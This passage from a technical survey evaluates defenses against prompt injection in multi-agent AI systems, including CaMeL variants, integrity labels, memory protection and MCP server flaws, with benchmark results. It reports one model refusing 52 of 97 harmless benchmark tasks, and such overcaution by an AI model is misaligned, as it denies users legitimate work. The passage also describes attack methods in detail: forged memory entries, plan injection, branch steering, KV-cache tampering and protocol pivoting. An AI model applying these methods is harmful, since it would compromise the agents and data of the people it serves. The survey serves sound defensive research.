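To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark, MultiAgentDojo. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: office work, banking, Slack and travel. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four workers and added an orchestrator. They paired each task with every attack goal in its setting and ran the resulting 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

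| Model | No CaMeL | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from giving each agent its own CaMeL. About nine of 4,745 attacks still succeeded against separate CaMeL agents, all by boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those too, but this is weak evidence by itself, because zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The better reason to prefer multi-CaMeL is that it closes a known gap. AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to cross from one agent to another, and an attacker who targeted this gap would probably succeed more often.

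### Newer models and persistent attackers

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without any defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models don't need CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and a real attacker can adapt.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people, who could adapt their attacks, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They knew which harmful action they had to cause, could see the conversation so far, and usually had to hide the attack from the user. They succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying, since successes against each model rose roughly in line with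 the number of attempts, and attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

These results don't support Wang's claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. GPT-5, which ranked most vulnerable on Wang's measure, carried out the harmful action in at most about 3% of attempts in the competition. Across the 13 models, higher scores on a science test went with slightly lower attack success (r = −0.31), but the link was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

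Attack success rates without defenses on MultiAgentDojo don't rise steadily with capability either. The weakest model and the two strongest had low rates, and the two in between had high ones. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task as well. The strongest models have probably had more training against injection.

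### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured any loss in task completion on MultiAgentDojo without attacks and on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four workers answer questions about industrial equipment. They left out 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the necessary data did not exist. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Separate | Multi | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Separate | Multi |
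|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

On AssetOpsBench, separate CaMeL agents lowered performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. On MultiAgentDojo, the corresponding average drops were 23.5 and 8.7 points.

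With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 8.0 points on AssetOpsBench and 20.6 on MultiAgentDojo, while Fable 5 lost 20.5 on AssetOpsBench. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest models, but that is true of only the first of these results. The older models did far worse on MultiAgentDojo, where GPT-4.1 lost more than two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its success rate fell only from 91.1% without CaMeL to 84.4% with multi-CaMeL. However, it can't have refused all 52 in every configuration, since it completed 67 of the 97 tasks without CaMeL. By subtraction, it completed 26 of the 52 without CaMeL and 13 with multi-CaMeL. Leaving these tasks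 out therefore makes the drop in success look smaller, and multi-CaMeL may have caused some of the refusals.

Most failures happened because the agent had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its program already allows for. It also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to the tool descriptions.

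Some of the parent's programs on AssetOpsBench also used the wrong data without detecting the error. When a worker couldn't find the requested date range or machine, it sometimes returned data for a similar one. In the invoice system, the reader might return last month's invoices because this month's folder is empty, so the program should check the date on each invoice before it continues.

The loss in task success is probably larger for open-ended work than these figures suggest. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (2026), and MultiAgentDojo uses the same 97 tasks. Policies would reduce success further. When Garby and colleagues ran single-agent CaMeL with GPT-5.2 three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, turning on the policies lowered the success rate from 66.7% to 37.5%.

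### False values in a correct plan

A fixed plan is most effective when an attack needs an action that the plan doesn't contain. Garby and colleagues found that the attack needed such an action in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking setting. In the other 47, the plan might already contain everything the attacker needed. For example, an attacker who wants money from the invoice system needs a payment, which the plan already includes.

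*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data without asking for any new action. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. Many worked by imitating the markers that separate one piece of data from the next, so that the quarantined model extracted the wrong value. Turning on policies reduced the rate only to 23.1%, because the implementation dropped the untrusted label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value, and the policies then treated false values as trusted.

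The same problem affects agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack on a version of CaMeL in which the program uses a quarantined model to find the upvote button for a particular post. Planted text on the page gives false coordinates to make the agent downvote a different post, without changing the program.

For invoices, a useful policy would allow an amount from an email only if it equals the amount on the purchase order, because blocking every value from an email would block every payment. The account already comes from the vendor register, so the email would only identify which order to pay.

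### Choosing among planned branches

Untrusted data can also determine which part of the plan runs. In the rewritten handoff, the ledger worker's answer decides whether the payment happens, so an email that tricks the worker's quarantined model into giving the wrong answer can cause a payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. The attack doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the plan already included the payment as a possible branch.

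Branch steering becomes a bigger problem as plans cover more situations. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo had 3.7 branches on average, while their own plans for operating a computer had 39.7. Many of these branches handle routine obstacles such as cookie notices. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Checking the screen against the page's code stopped only some versions of this attack.

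A more reliable defense is to limit in advance what each branch of a plan may do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system in which the planning model limits the websites, tools and values each branch may use before the agent reads anything untrusted. Ordinary code then checks every outgoing web request and tool call against the current branch's limits.

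On their benchmark, branch steering succeeded in 89.5% of cases against a plain two-model agent and in none against COBRA, which kept 97% of the plain agent's success on harmless tasks. The zero is limited evidence of security because an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that moment. An attack that stayed within a limit the planning model had set too loosely might not have counted.

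In a test on another benchmark, COBRA stopped more attacks when its limits were more detailed. When it could restrict only which websites the agent contacted, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded, because they misused a permitted site. When it also had a list of each site's operations, none succeeded. Even then, code can check only what appears in the request. If a shop's checkout request lists the items but not the total, COBRA can't enforce a spending limit.

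COBRA's fixed plans also reduce the number of tasks it completes. With Sonnet-5 in both roles, it completed 38.8% of a set of computer tasks, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent using the same model.

The invoice system's payment branch needs no new limits because the harness's own checks just before paying already prevent a false payment if the ledger worker gives a wrong answer.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

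Some tasks are hard to express as a fixed plan. One banking task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that translated each instruction into a tool call. The program didn't change while it ran, but it let the file's author choose the actions. Garby and colleagues saw two attacks succeed this way with the policies turned off.

The interpreter by Garby and colleagues has a command, *endorse*, for treating untrusted data as trusted. The planning model decides where to use it before the agent reads anything. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the command blocked this attack but also made some legitimate tasks impossible. Tracking untrusted data cannot resolve such cases, because the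 user did ask the agent to rely on the file.

Suppose a vendor's email says that the invoice is on the vendor's website, and the plan has no step for that. As in *Kaer*, the worker's program could return a code from a fixed list, such as "invoice is elsewhere". The harness could then ask the bookkeeper whether to start a new plan that includes the website. An attacker could trigger the question but couldn't write the new plan.

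Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, with a new session for each task. If a worker retains context from earlier tasks, untrusted text from those tasks may reach its planning model. The same can happen if agents exchange messages through a queue or share a memory, because text can then bypass the two channels.

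## Write permissions on shared context, memory and files

Multi-CaMeL does not protect memory that an agent keeps between tasks. An attacker who can write to that memory can leave a false entry, which the agent will read later and may mistake for one of its own notes.

### Attacks that need only write access

Agents that browse the web often keep their history and current plan on the user's device or with an outside storage service, where other software may be able to change them. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested what an attacker can do by changing this stored data but not the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. In *plan injection*, the attacker adds steps to the agent's stored plan.

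Their main target, Agent-E, has a planner that reviews the stored plan after every step. When an added step was unrelated to the user's request, Agent-E never sent out private data. Attacks that led up to the theft through plausible steps succeeded in 53.3% of runs. If the user wanted a recipe, for example, the altered plan might go on to look for restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the closest one, and send the address to an outside site. When the added steps were on the same topic as the request, attacks succeeded most often at changing opinions (94.7%) and least often at changing facts (18.7%).

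Marking web content as data and adding safety rules to the agents' standing instructions sharply reduced ordinary prompt injection, but a single altered plan still succeeded in 46% of attempts against Agent-E and 63% against Browser-use, a simpler agent without a separate planner. The markers probably failed to stop this because they cover only web content, and the agent treats a stored plan as its own. These tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so newer models might detect more altered plans. A signature on the plan would expose the added steps regardless of which model reads it. Notes from earlier jobs are harder to protect this way because many agents constantly add to them.

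*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates FARMA, an attack that forges an agent's record of its own past decisions. A false entry states that a check has already taken place, rather than telling the agent to skip it. The attacker writes three such entries, then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent, so that a defense that looks for unusual entries classifies the false ones as normal.

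The researchers ran each task once with an empty memory and once with the forged entries. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with the empty memory and did what the attacker wanted with the forged entries. An agent that imports medical records skipped validation in all 50 trials with each of three models. The attack worked less often on a question-answering agent (52% of trials) and a shopping agent (48%), probably because both could also see competing evidence. The researchers expect financial approvals to be as exposed as the medical records, since both involve a yes-or-no decision that an old record may seem to settle.

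Their defense, SENTINEL, checks each new entry for five signs of forgery, such as citing more past runs than the memory contains, and rejects it if it shows at least three. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for medical records and shopping and 6% for questions, with no false alarms on 326 genuine entries. But the researchers had taken the suspicious phrases it looks for from their own attack, and when they reworded the attack to avoid them, SENTINEL gave no significant protection. Its check on where entries came from also failed, because the attacker filled in the source field and wrote that the entry came from the agent.

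### Dividing the context by writer

A *write-scoped permission* names exactly which parts of the context, memory or files an agent may change. To enforce one, the harness has to store the context in separate parts instead of as one running text. For the invoice system, the parts could be these:

| Part | Who may write it | A change the harness refuses |
|---|---|---|
| User request | The bookkeeper, through their own login | The orchestrator raises the limit to 50,000 |
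| Plan | The orchestrator, before any worker starts; later versions follow the rules for revising a signed plan | A worker removes the ledger check |
| Tool results | The harness, which copies each result and records its source | The ledger worker changes "no match" to "match" |
| Worker notes | Each worker, in its own section | The invoice reader leaves a note in the ledger worker's name |
| Final decision | The harness, after it has checked the orchestrator's proposal | A worker adds a payment after the approval |

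The harness identifies the writer of an entry by the connection the entry arrives on, and ignores any author named in the entry. Nobody edits an existing entry. A correction is a new entry that refers to the old one, so a tamper-evident log can cover both.

Under these rules, a hijacked invoice reader could still write a note saying that the unregistered company passed every check last week. But the note would appear under the reader's name, and the harness would look for the company in the vendor register, which no worker can change.

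However, these permissions protect only the stored copy. When the harness assembles the orchestrator's context, it combines the request, the plan and the notes into one text again. A false note can then influence whatever the orchestrator writes next, including the parts it has permission to write, so the system also needs rules about reading.

### Integrity levels

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from 1977, covers both. It gives a level of trustworthiness to every piece of data and to every *subject*, meaning a person or program that acts on data. A subject may write only at or below its own level, and may read only at or above it. If I(s) is the subject's level and I(o) is the level of the data, then

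- s may write o only if I(o) ≤ I(s)
- s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s)

Suppose the bookkeeper's request, the plan, the firm's own records and the final decision have a high integrity level, while emails and everything derived from them have a low one. The invoice reader works at the low level, so it can write notes but can't change the plan. The orchestrator works at the high level, so it can't read the invoice reader's report. This stops the attack, but the job can't be done either, because the orchestrator never finds out which invoices have arrived.

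A variant called the *low-water mark* lets a subject read anything but lowers its level to match what it has read:

I(s) ← min(I(s), I(o))

In the invoice system, it would work like this:

1. The orchestrator starts at the high level and writes the plan.
2. It reads the report on the first email and drops to the low level.
3. It can still write notes, but it can no longer revise the plan or propose the final decision.
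4. Any other agent that reads those notes drops to the low level too.

A single email is enough to make the whole session untrusted, including unrelated notes about purchase orders. A secrecy rule from 1969 had the same problem in reverse, making a public dictionary secret if someone writing a secret report looked up a word in it.

*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling each memory entry separately instead. In its example, a session contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. A single label for the session would have to be both secret and untrusted, which would make most of its memory unusable. The design splits the conversation by source, works out which sources support each new entry, and gives the entry the least restrictive label that still fits. In the invoice system, an amount copied from an email would be labeled low and an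 account number from the vendor register high, even if the orchestrator had read both in the same session.

The weak point is identifying each entry's sources. An attacker can write text that blurs where one source ends and another begins, so an entry based on an email might get a high label. Using one label for the whole session avoids this error. Zou and colleagues accept the risk to keep the memory usable, and rely on separate limits on tools to contain any damage. They don't measure how often the labels would be wrong.

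### Labels in FIDES and SPA

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses something close to the low-water mark but tries to keep the integrity level from dropping. It labels the planning model's whole context by combining the labels of everything the model has read, then checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the call's arguments. To keep the context trusted, it can hide a tool result from the planning model, which can still use the result without reading it. The paper uses a formal model to show that this kind of tracking can enforce integrity policies. In tests on AgentDojo, FIDES completed a wide range of tasks, though it did modestly worse than unprotected systems.

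Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, extend labels to memory that outlasts a request. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number, so even a correct plan would pay the wrong account. SPA works like this:

1. As in CaMeL, a planning model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. It sees a description of what the system stored earlier, such as "details of the invoice", but not the contents.
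2. A program computes a label for every value in the plan. A value made from several others is as confidential as the most confidential of them and as trusted as the least trusted. A summary of an untrusted email therefore stays untrusted.
3. The program rejects the plan if any value is less trusted than the receiving tool requires. A step that runs only under some condition also takes on the label of the data in that condition.
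4. If the plan passes, the system runs it and stores the results with their labels. When Tuesday's plan retrieves Monday's invoice, the label comes back with it.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version in which each task is spread over several requests.

| Test | Labels enforced | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | No | 53.0% | 0.4% |
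| Single requests | Yes | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests | No | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests | Yes | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Enforcing the labels reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and prevented very few attacks, because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. In two of the attacks counted as successes in the last row, SPA had rejected the plan. The test also provides little evidence about poisoned memory. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when the planning model could read everything stored earlier, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attack was a weak test of this threat. The argument for SPA's labels therefore depends on the rule itself, which would block the attacker's account number on Tuesday however convincing it looked.

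The same rule would stop the bookkeeper's legitimate payments, because the amount comes from an untrusted email and the payment tool requires trusted data. With single requests, SPA rejected about 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool of this kind. Girrens and Wang suggest raising a value's trust level after an explicit check, which for invoices could be the comparison with the purchase order.

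### A shared memory service in production

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a working service that stores memory for groups of agents. Each entry records its writer and who may see it: one agent, one group, or everyone in the customer's organization. Each agent has a trust level from 0 to 3. At level 0 it can only read, at 1 it can write within its own group, at 2 it can read other groups' entries, and at 3 it can write to other groups.

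The researchers created 50 chains of four entries, with each entry derived from the one before. Using the authorship records, they traced every chain back to its start, with the correct writer at each step.

MemClaw's access rules let an agent at level 1 fetch another group's entry if it knew the entry's identifier, because the code checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The operator fixed this the next day, and all 36 later attempts failed. In 43.9% of 164 searches that should have found nothing, MemClaw returned an entry from outside the chosen scope. Those searches used a key valid for the whole organization, so the fault was in the search filter and no agent exceeded its permissions. A separate test of 80 searches from other groups found no leaks.

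These tests covered reading. None had an agent try to write to another group's memory without permission, which would matter more for integrity.

MemClaw also replaces outdated facts. In all 90 cases where it accepted two contradictory entries, it marked the older one as outdated. But a duplicate filter had already rejected 206 of the 400 test entries. Some of the test entries were repetitive, but a correction that changes only one word can also look like a duplicate.

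The filter might reject a genuine correction to a vendor's account number. If the newest entry always takes precedence, a later false number will replace the true one. Biba's rule suggests preventing the second problem by letting a new entry replace an old one only if the new entry's writer has an integrity level at least as high as the old entry's.

### What PerMIT proves

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats only what the user typed and exact values the user has confirmed as trusted. For everything else in memory, the agent's main model sees a reference but can't read the contents, which a quarantined model searches. Before the agent can read an untrusted value or use it in a sensitive tool, a confirmation gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The user, or a language model acting on the user's behalf, then accepts or rejects the value.

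For a memory with a single user, Jiang and colleagues proved two properties and checked the proofs in the language Lean:

- **Action integrity:** every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is exactly what the user typed, or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity:** hidden memory can affect the agent only through what the gate displays. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting conditions, user inputs and random choices but different untrusted memory. If D is everything the gate displays, together with the decisions made there, and B is everything the agent does, then D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

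The proofs assume that labels match the true sources, that stored entries never change, and that the gate displays values faithfully. Both properties hold even if the bookkeeper confirms the wrong account number, because a value counts as trusted in PerMIT when its origin is known and the user has authorized it, whether or not it is correct.

A confirmation also covers more than one payment, because it is tied to a value and a tool but not to the task, the time or the other arguments. Once the bookkeeper has confirmed two vendors' accounts and two amounts for the payment tool, the agent could pay one vendor the other's amount without triggering another confirmation. The gate should therefore confirm the account, amount and invoice number together, for a single use.

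Besides the proofs, Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which false content enters memory in one session and takes effect in a later one. Even when the gate accepted everything, no more than 10% of attacks succeeded against any of four models. When a language model made the decisions, none succeeded. By comparison, 80% of attacks succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 with an ordinary searchable memory and no defense. The zeros for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are uninformative because it also resisted every attack without PerMIT. Average scores on useful memory tasks were 0 to 6 percentage points lower when each model acted as its own gate than when a user who always decided correctly did so. Nobody has yet tested attackers who adapt their text to fool the model at the gate.

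PerMIT can also pool confirmations across users, so that an entry needs no further confirmation once enough users have accepted it. None of 12 planted injections reached that status in a test with groups of agents. In simulations, the risk rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

### Separate directories for files

Files need write permissions too, but these are hard to enforce in a shared folder. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 open-source systems that use agents to test the security of other computers. An attacker may take over the worker agent, because it deals with machines that may be hostile. In 10 of the 12 systems, the researchers could use a compromised worker to gain some access to the operator's machine.

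They advise against sharing directories between the worker and the orchestrator, for two reasons. First, one misplaced file can be enough for an attacker. In two of the systems, the shared directory contained the system's own code, so a compromised worker could alter the code and keep control after a reset. Second, a worker can put files there with little scrutiny, including a script that the user later opens and runs.

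Pasquini and colleagues recommend separate directories and a single channel for results. The channel is a tool that copies one file from the worker into an isolated directory on the orchestrator's side. Because every file arrives at the same point, the harness can inspect it or ask a person to approve it. Any tool that saves a file under a name chosen by a model also has to check that name, because a name that points to another directory could make the tool overwrite something important, as Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file.

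In the invoice system, the orchestrator could draft the payment list in its own directory. The harness would copy the list to a directory that only the harness can write to, and would record the list's digest. The manager and the payment worker would then read the same copy.

### What write permissions can't catch

Like a valid signature, the right writer and the right label don't show that the ledger worker's report is true.

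Summaries cause a different problem because they mix sources. The orchestrator's summary of a day's work might draw on the bookkeeper's request, the vendor register and three emails. If the summary takes the lowest label among these sources, as in SPA, nothing in it can authorize a payment. If it takes the orchestrator's high label, the attacker's text becomes trusted. It is safer to keep the original entries beside the summary and take any value needed for a payment from those entries.

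Rules about text also fail when agents don't exchange text. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *key-value cache* (KV cache) to avoid recomputing them. If two agents run on the same model, one can hand over its cache, and the other can continue as if it had read the text itself.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a system in which specialists send a coordinator their caches along with short written statements. On 65 questions whose evidence was divided among the specialists, exactly correct answers rose from 23.1% when the specialists shared text to 33.8% when they shared caches. The sample is small, so part of the gain may be chance. The caches took up about 279 megabytes per question, and neither a person nor a program can tell what they contain by reading the written statements.

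In one attack, the researchers assumed an attacker who could calculate how the coordinator would respond to a changed cache. Altering the caches reduced accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7%, and a check for unusually large or small values caught none of the altered caches.

Brito and Baquero got better results with authentication, using an HMAC tag that covers the cache's digest, the sender, the session and the written statement. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. It doesn't protect against a compromised specialist that produces a valid tag for a harmful cache.

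In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) try to close that gap with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the cache's numbers that depends on a secret key. Their checks gave the right result in all 1,500 handoffs they tested, with no false alarms. But each agent holds the key to its own watermark, so a compromised agent can mark a harmful cache as genuine. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that rechecking the watermarks at later handoffs only partly solves this. There is little reason to take that risk in the invoice system, because its handoffs contain only a few fields, each of which the harness can check as long as it is text.

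## Combined controls in tests and in deployed systems

Each control described so far lets through some attacks that another control may stop. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy tested four controls separately and together, and reported that successful injections fell from 31.2% of attempts to 4.2%.

### Four defenses and fourteen attack routes

Paul and Nandy's system, which analyzed companies' financial filings, had an orchestrator and five workers, one each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and the final output. The attacker could control content that at least one agent read, but not the agents themselves. Paul and Nandy defined 14 attack routes and wrote 50 attacks for each, revising those that failed to get past the safety instructions in the agents' prompts. An attack succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. They tested GPT-4o,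 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all long outdated, and reported the highest success rate among the three models for each route.

With message signing and provenance tracking, every message carries a signature and a record of the agent that wrote it, the task it came from and the earlier contributors. The receiver quarantines unsigned messages. Sanitization checks each message's format, limits its length and runs a classifier that looks for instructions. With scoped tool access, a gateway refuses calls to any tool outside an agent's role. Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with a map of the expected routes.

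The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column averages the others, weighted by the number of routes.

| Defense | User input (3 routes) | Tool results (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator's coordination (3) | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Signing with provenance | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
| Sanitization | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
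| Scoped tool access | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The published 4.2% doesn't match the rates in the bottom row, which average 3.2%. Either figure would be a large improvement.

Sanitization was the most effective single defense, but it relies on a classifier that an attacker can try to fool, and most of the attacks that succeeded against all four defenses had passed its checks. Scoped access blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but about a quarter of attacks still succeeded, presumably by corrupting what an agent wrote.

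The defenses added 225 milliseconds to a job of 4.8 seconds with 15 messages. False alarms could be a bigger problem than this delay. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content, so if it checked each of the 15 messages once and its errors were independent, about 30% of legitimate jobs would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy did not measure how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed. They also kept the attacks fixed rather than adapting them to the four defenses.

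### What the signatures contributed

Signing with provenance reduced successful attacks through agents' messages by 91%. Paul and Nandy's explanation, that attackers cannot forge a valid signature for injected instructions, does not account for hijacked agents. If an email hijacks the invoice reader, the harness signs the reader's report like any other, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature. In Chen and colleagues' tests, signing the manifest likewise made no difference to false notices that arrived in tool results.

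The four routes in this category need different remedies:

| Route | Success before | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's report contains instructions | 36% | A rule against acting on reports that draw on outside content, which needs provenance |
| A long report pushes the receiver's standing instructions out of its context | 28% | A length limit |
| A report imitates a system message | 34% | A signature, if the harness uses it to establish who wrote the text |
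| A worker requests subtasks outside the planned chain | 26% | Provenance, if the harness compares it with the plan |

If the attacks came through agents with valid keys, provenance probably accounted for most of the protection. But the test may have delivered some attacks as unsigned messages, which the quarantine rule would stop easily. In that case, the result would be only weak evidence of protection against a hijacked worker. Testing signing and provenance separately would have settled the question, but Paul and Nandy did not do this.

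The numbers raise further doubts. Paul and Nandy do not list the long-report attack among those that signing prevents. If it still succeeded 28% of the time, the average for the category could not fall below 7%, yet they report 2.8%. Sanitization includes a length limit but had no effect on this category. With 50 attacks on each of four routes, the average can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so 2.8% must come from a different number of attempts or another way of averaging.

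Earlier work suggests that provenance helps only if something enforces it. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied injections that spread from one agent to the next. They tested "LLM Tagging", which labels messages by origin, and found that neither the labels nor the older defenses were sufficient alone, although combinations worked well. A model can read a label and still follow the text beneath it, so in the invoice system the harness itself should act on the provenance record, for example by refusing any plan change based on an email.

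### Tool servers that fetched any address

In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published an update on flaws in deployed MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organizations had fixed *server-side request forgery*, in which the server requests a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Whoever steers the agent can make the server contact internal systems that are closed to outsiders.

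| Organization | System | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | MCP Toolbox for Databases | 8.0 out of 10 | Lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges, and a check against changing addresses |
| JPMorgan Chase | A server for searching documentation | Medium | Deployed, details not given |
| Weaviate | Its module for Google services | Not given | Only Google's own addresses allowed |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | The server for France's open-data platform | Not given | Deployed, details not given |
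| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | The city government's server | Not given | Deployed, details not given |

Mohiuddin said that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports a flaw at the security company Rapid7 that was rated 2.7 and fixed in September.

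The argument behind these reports dates from May. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes attackers who enter through one agent protocol and exploit its trust in another. Mohiuddin's June draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), gives this sequence:

1. A hostile instruction enters content that an agent reads.
2. The agent uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service.
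3. It delegates a task through A2A to another agent, which inherits its trust.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

iXBT and Infobae describe the October cases as instructions passing from agent to agent. The fixes that Stanciuc describes are narrower. They close the second step, which an attacker could exploit in a system with only one agent. They don't establish that anyone carried an attack through the whole sequence at these organizations. The entry for Google's flaw in NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) confirms that a malicious prompt could trigger it, but Google's rating, which is the source of the 8.0, records no reported exploitation. It rates the potential for exposing data and for changing it as high.

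According to iXBT, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection. That fairly describes how the attack starts, but the server flaw is a separate problem, because a server that checks addresses properly will refuse an internal address whether it came from an injection or a careless user.

Mohiuddin predicted that unrelated teams would make the same mistake, and JPMorgan's case supports this. Its server was based on an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. JPMorgan's version had two tools that did, and only one of them used an allowlist. However, five cases don't show how common the mistake is.

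Signing the tool call wouldn't have helped, because the agent did make the call. An allowlist would have, but it has to check more than the text of the address. A domain name can lead to a public machine during the check and an internal one a moment later, and a permitted site can redirect the server elsewhere. Mohiuddin's draft therefore requires the server to check the actual IP address when it connects, and again after every redirect. It also recommends a network restriction outside the server's code, which would still apply if the check had a bug.

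### Guidance and adoption

The draft is one person's proposal to the body that sets internet standards, and it was due to expire on December 3, 2026. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications. Its list for agentic systems includes insecure communication between agents. In an article by David C, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises limiting the damage an injection can do.

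MCP leaves much of that work to developers. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that software built on Anthropic's original MCP code would run any operating-system command given as the start command for a local tool server, even if the server failed to start. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX ran commands this way on six companies' live services. Anthropic replied that this was expected behavior, since the user has to approve the change. It later updated its policy to stress that developers are responsible for securing their code. OX answered that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to find and fix the same weakness.

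The largest revision of MCP, released on July 28, 2026, added better support for authorization. The four main development kits supported the revision by the end of the first day. But Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that it also moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the endpoints they run.

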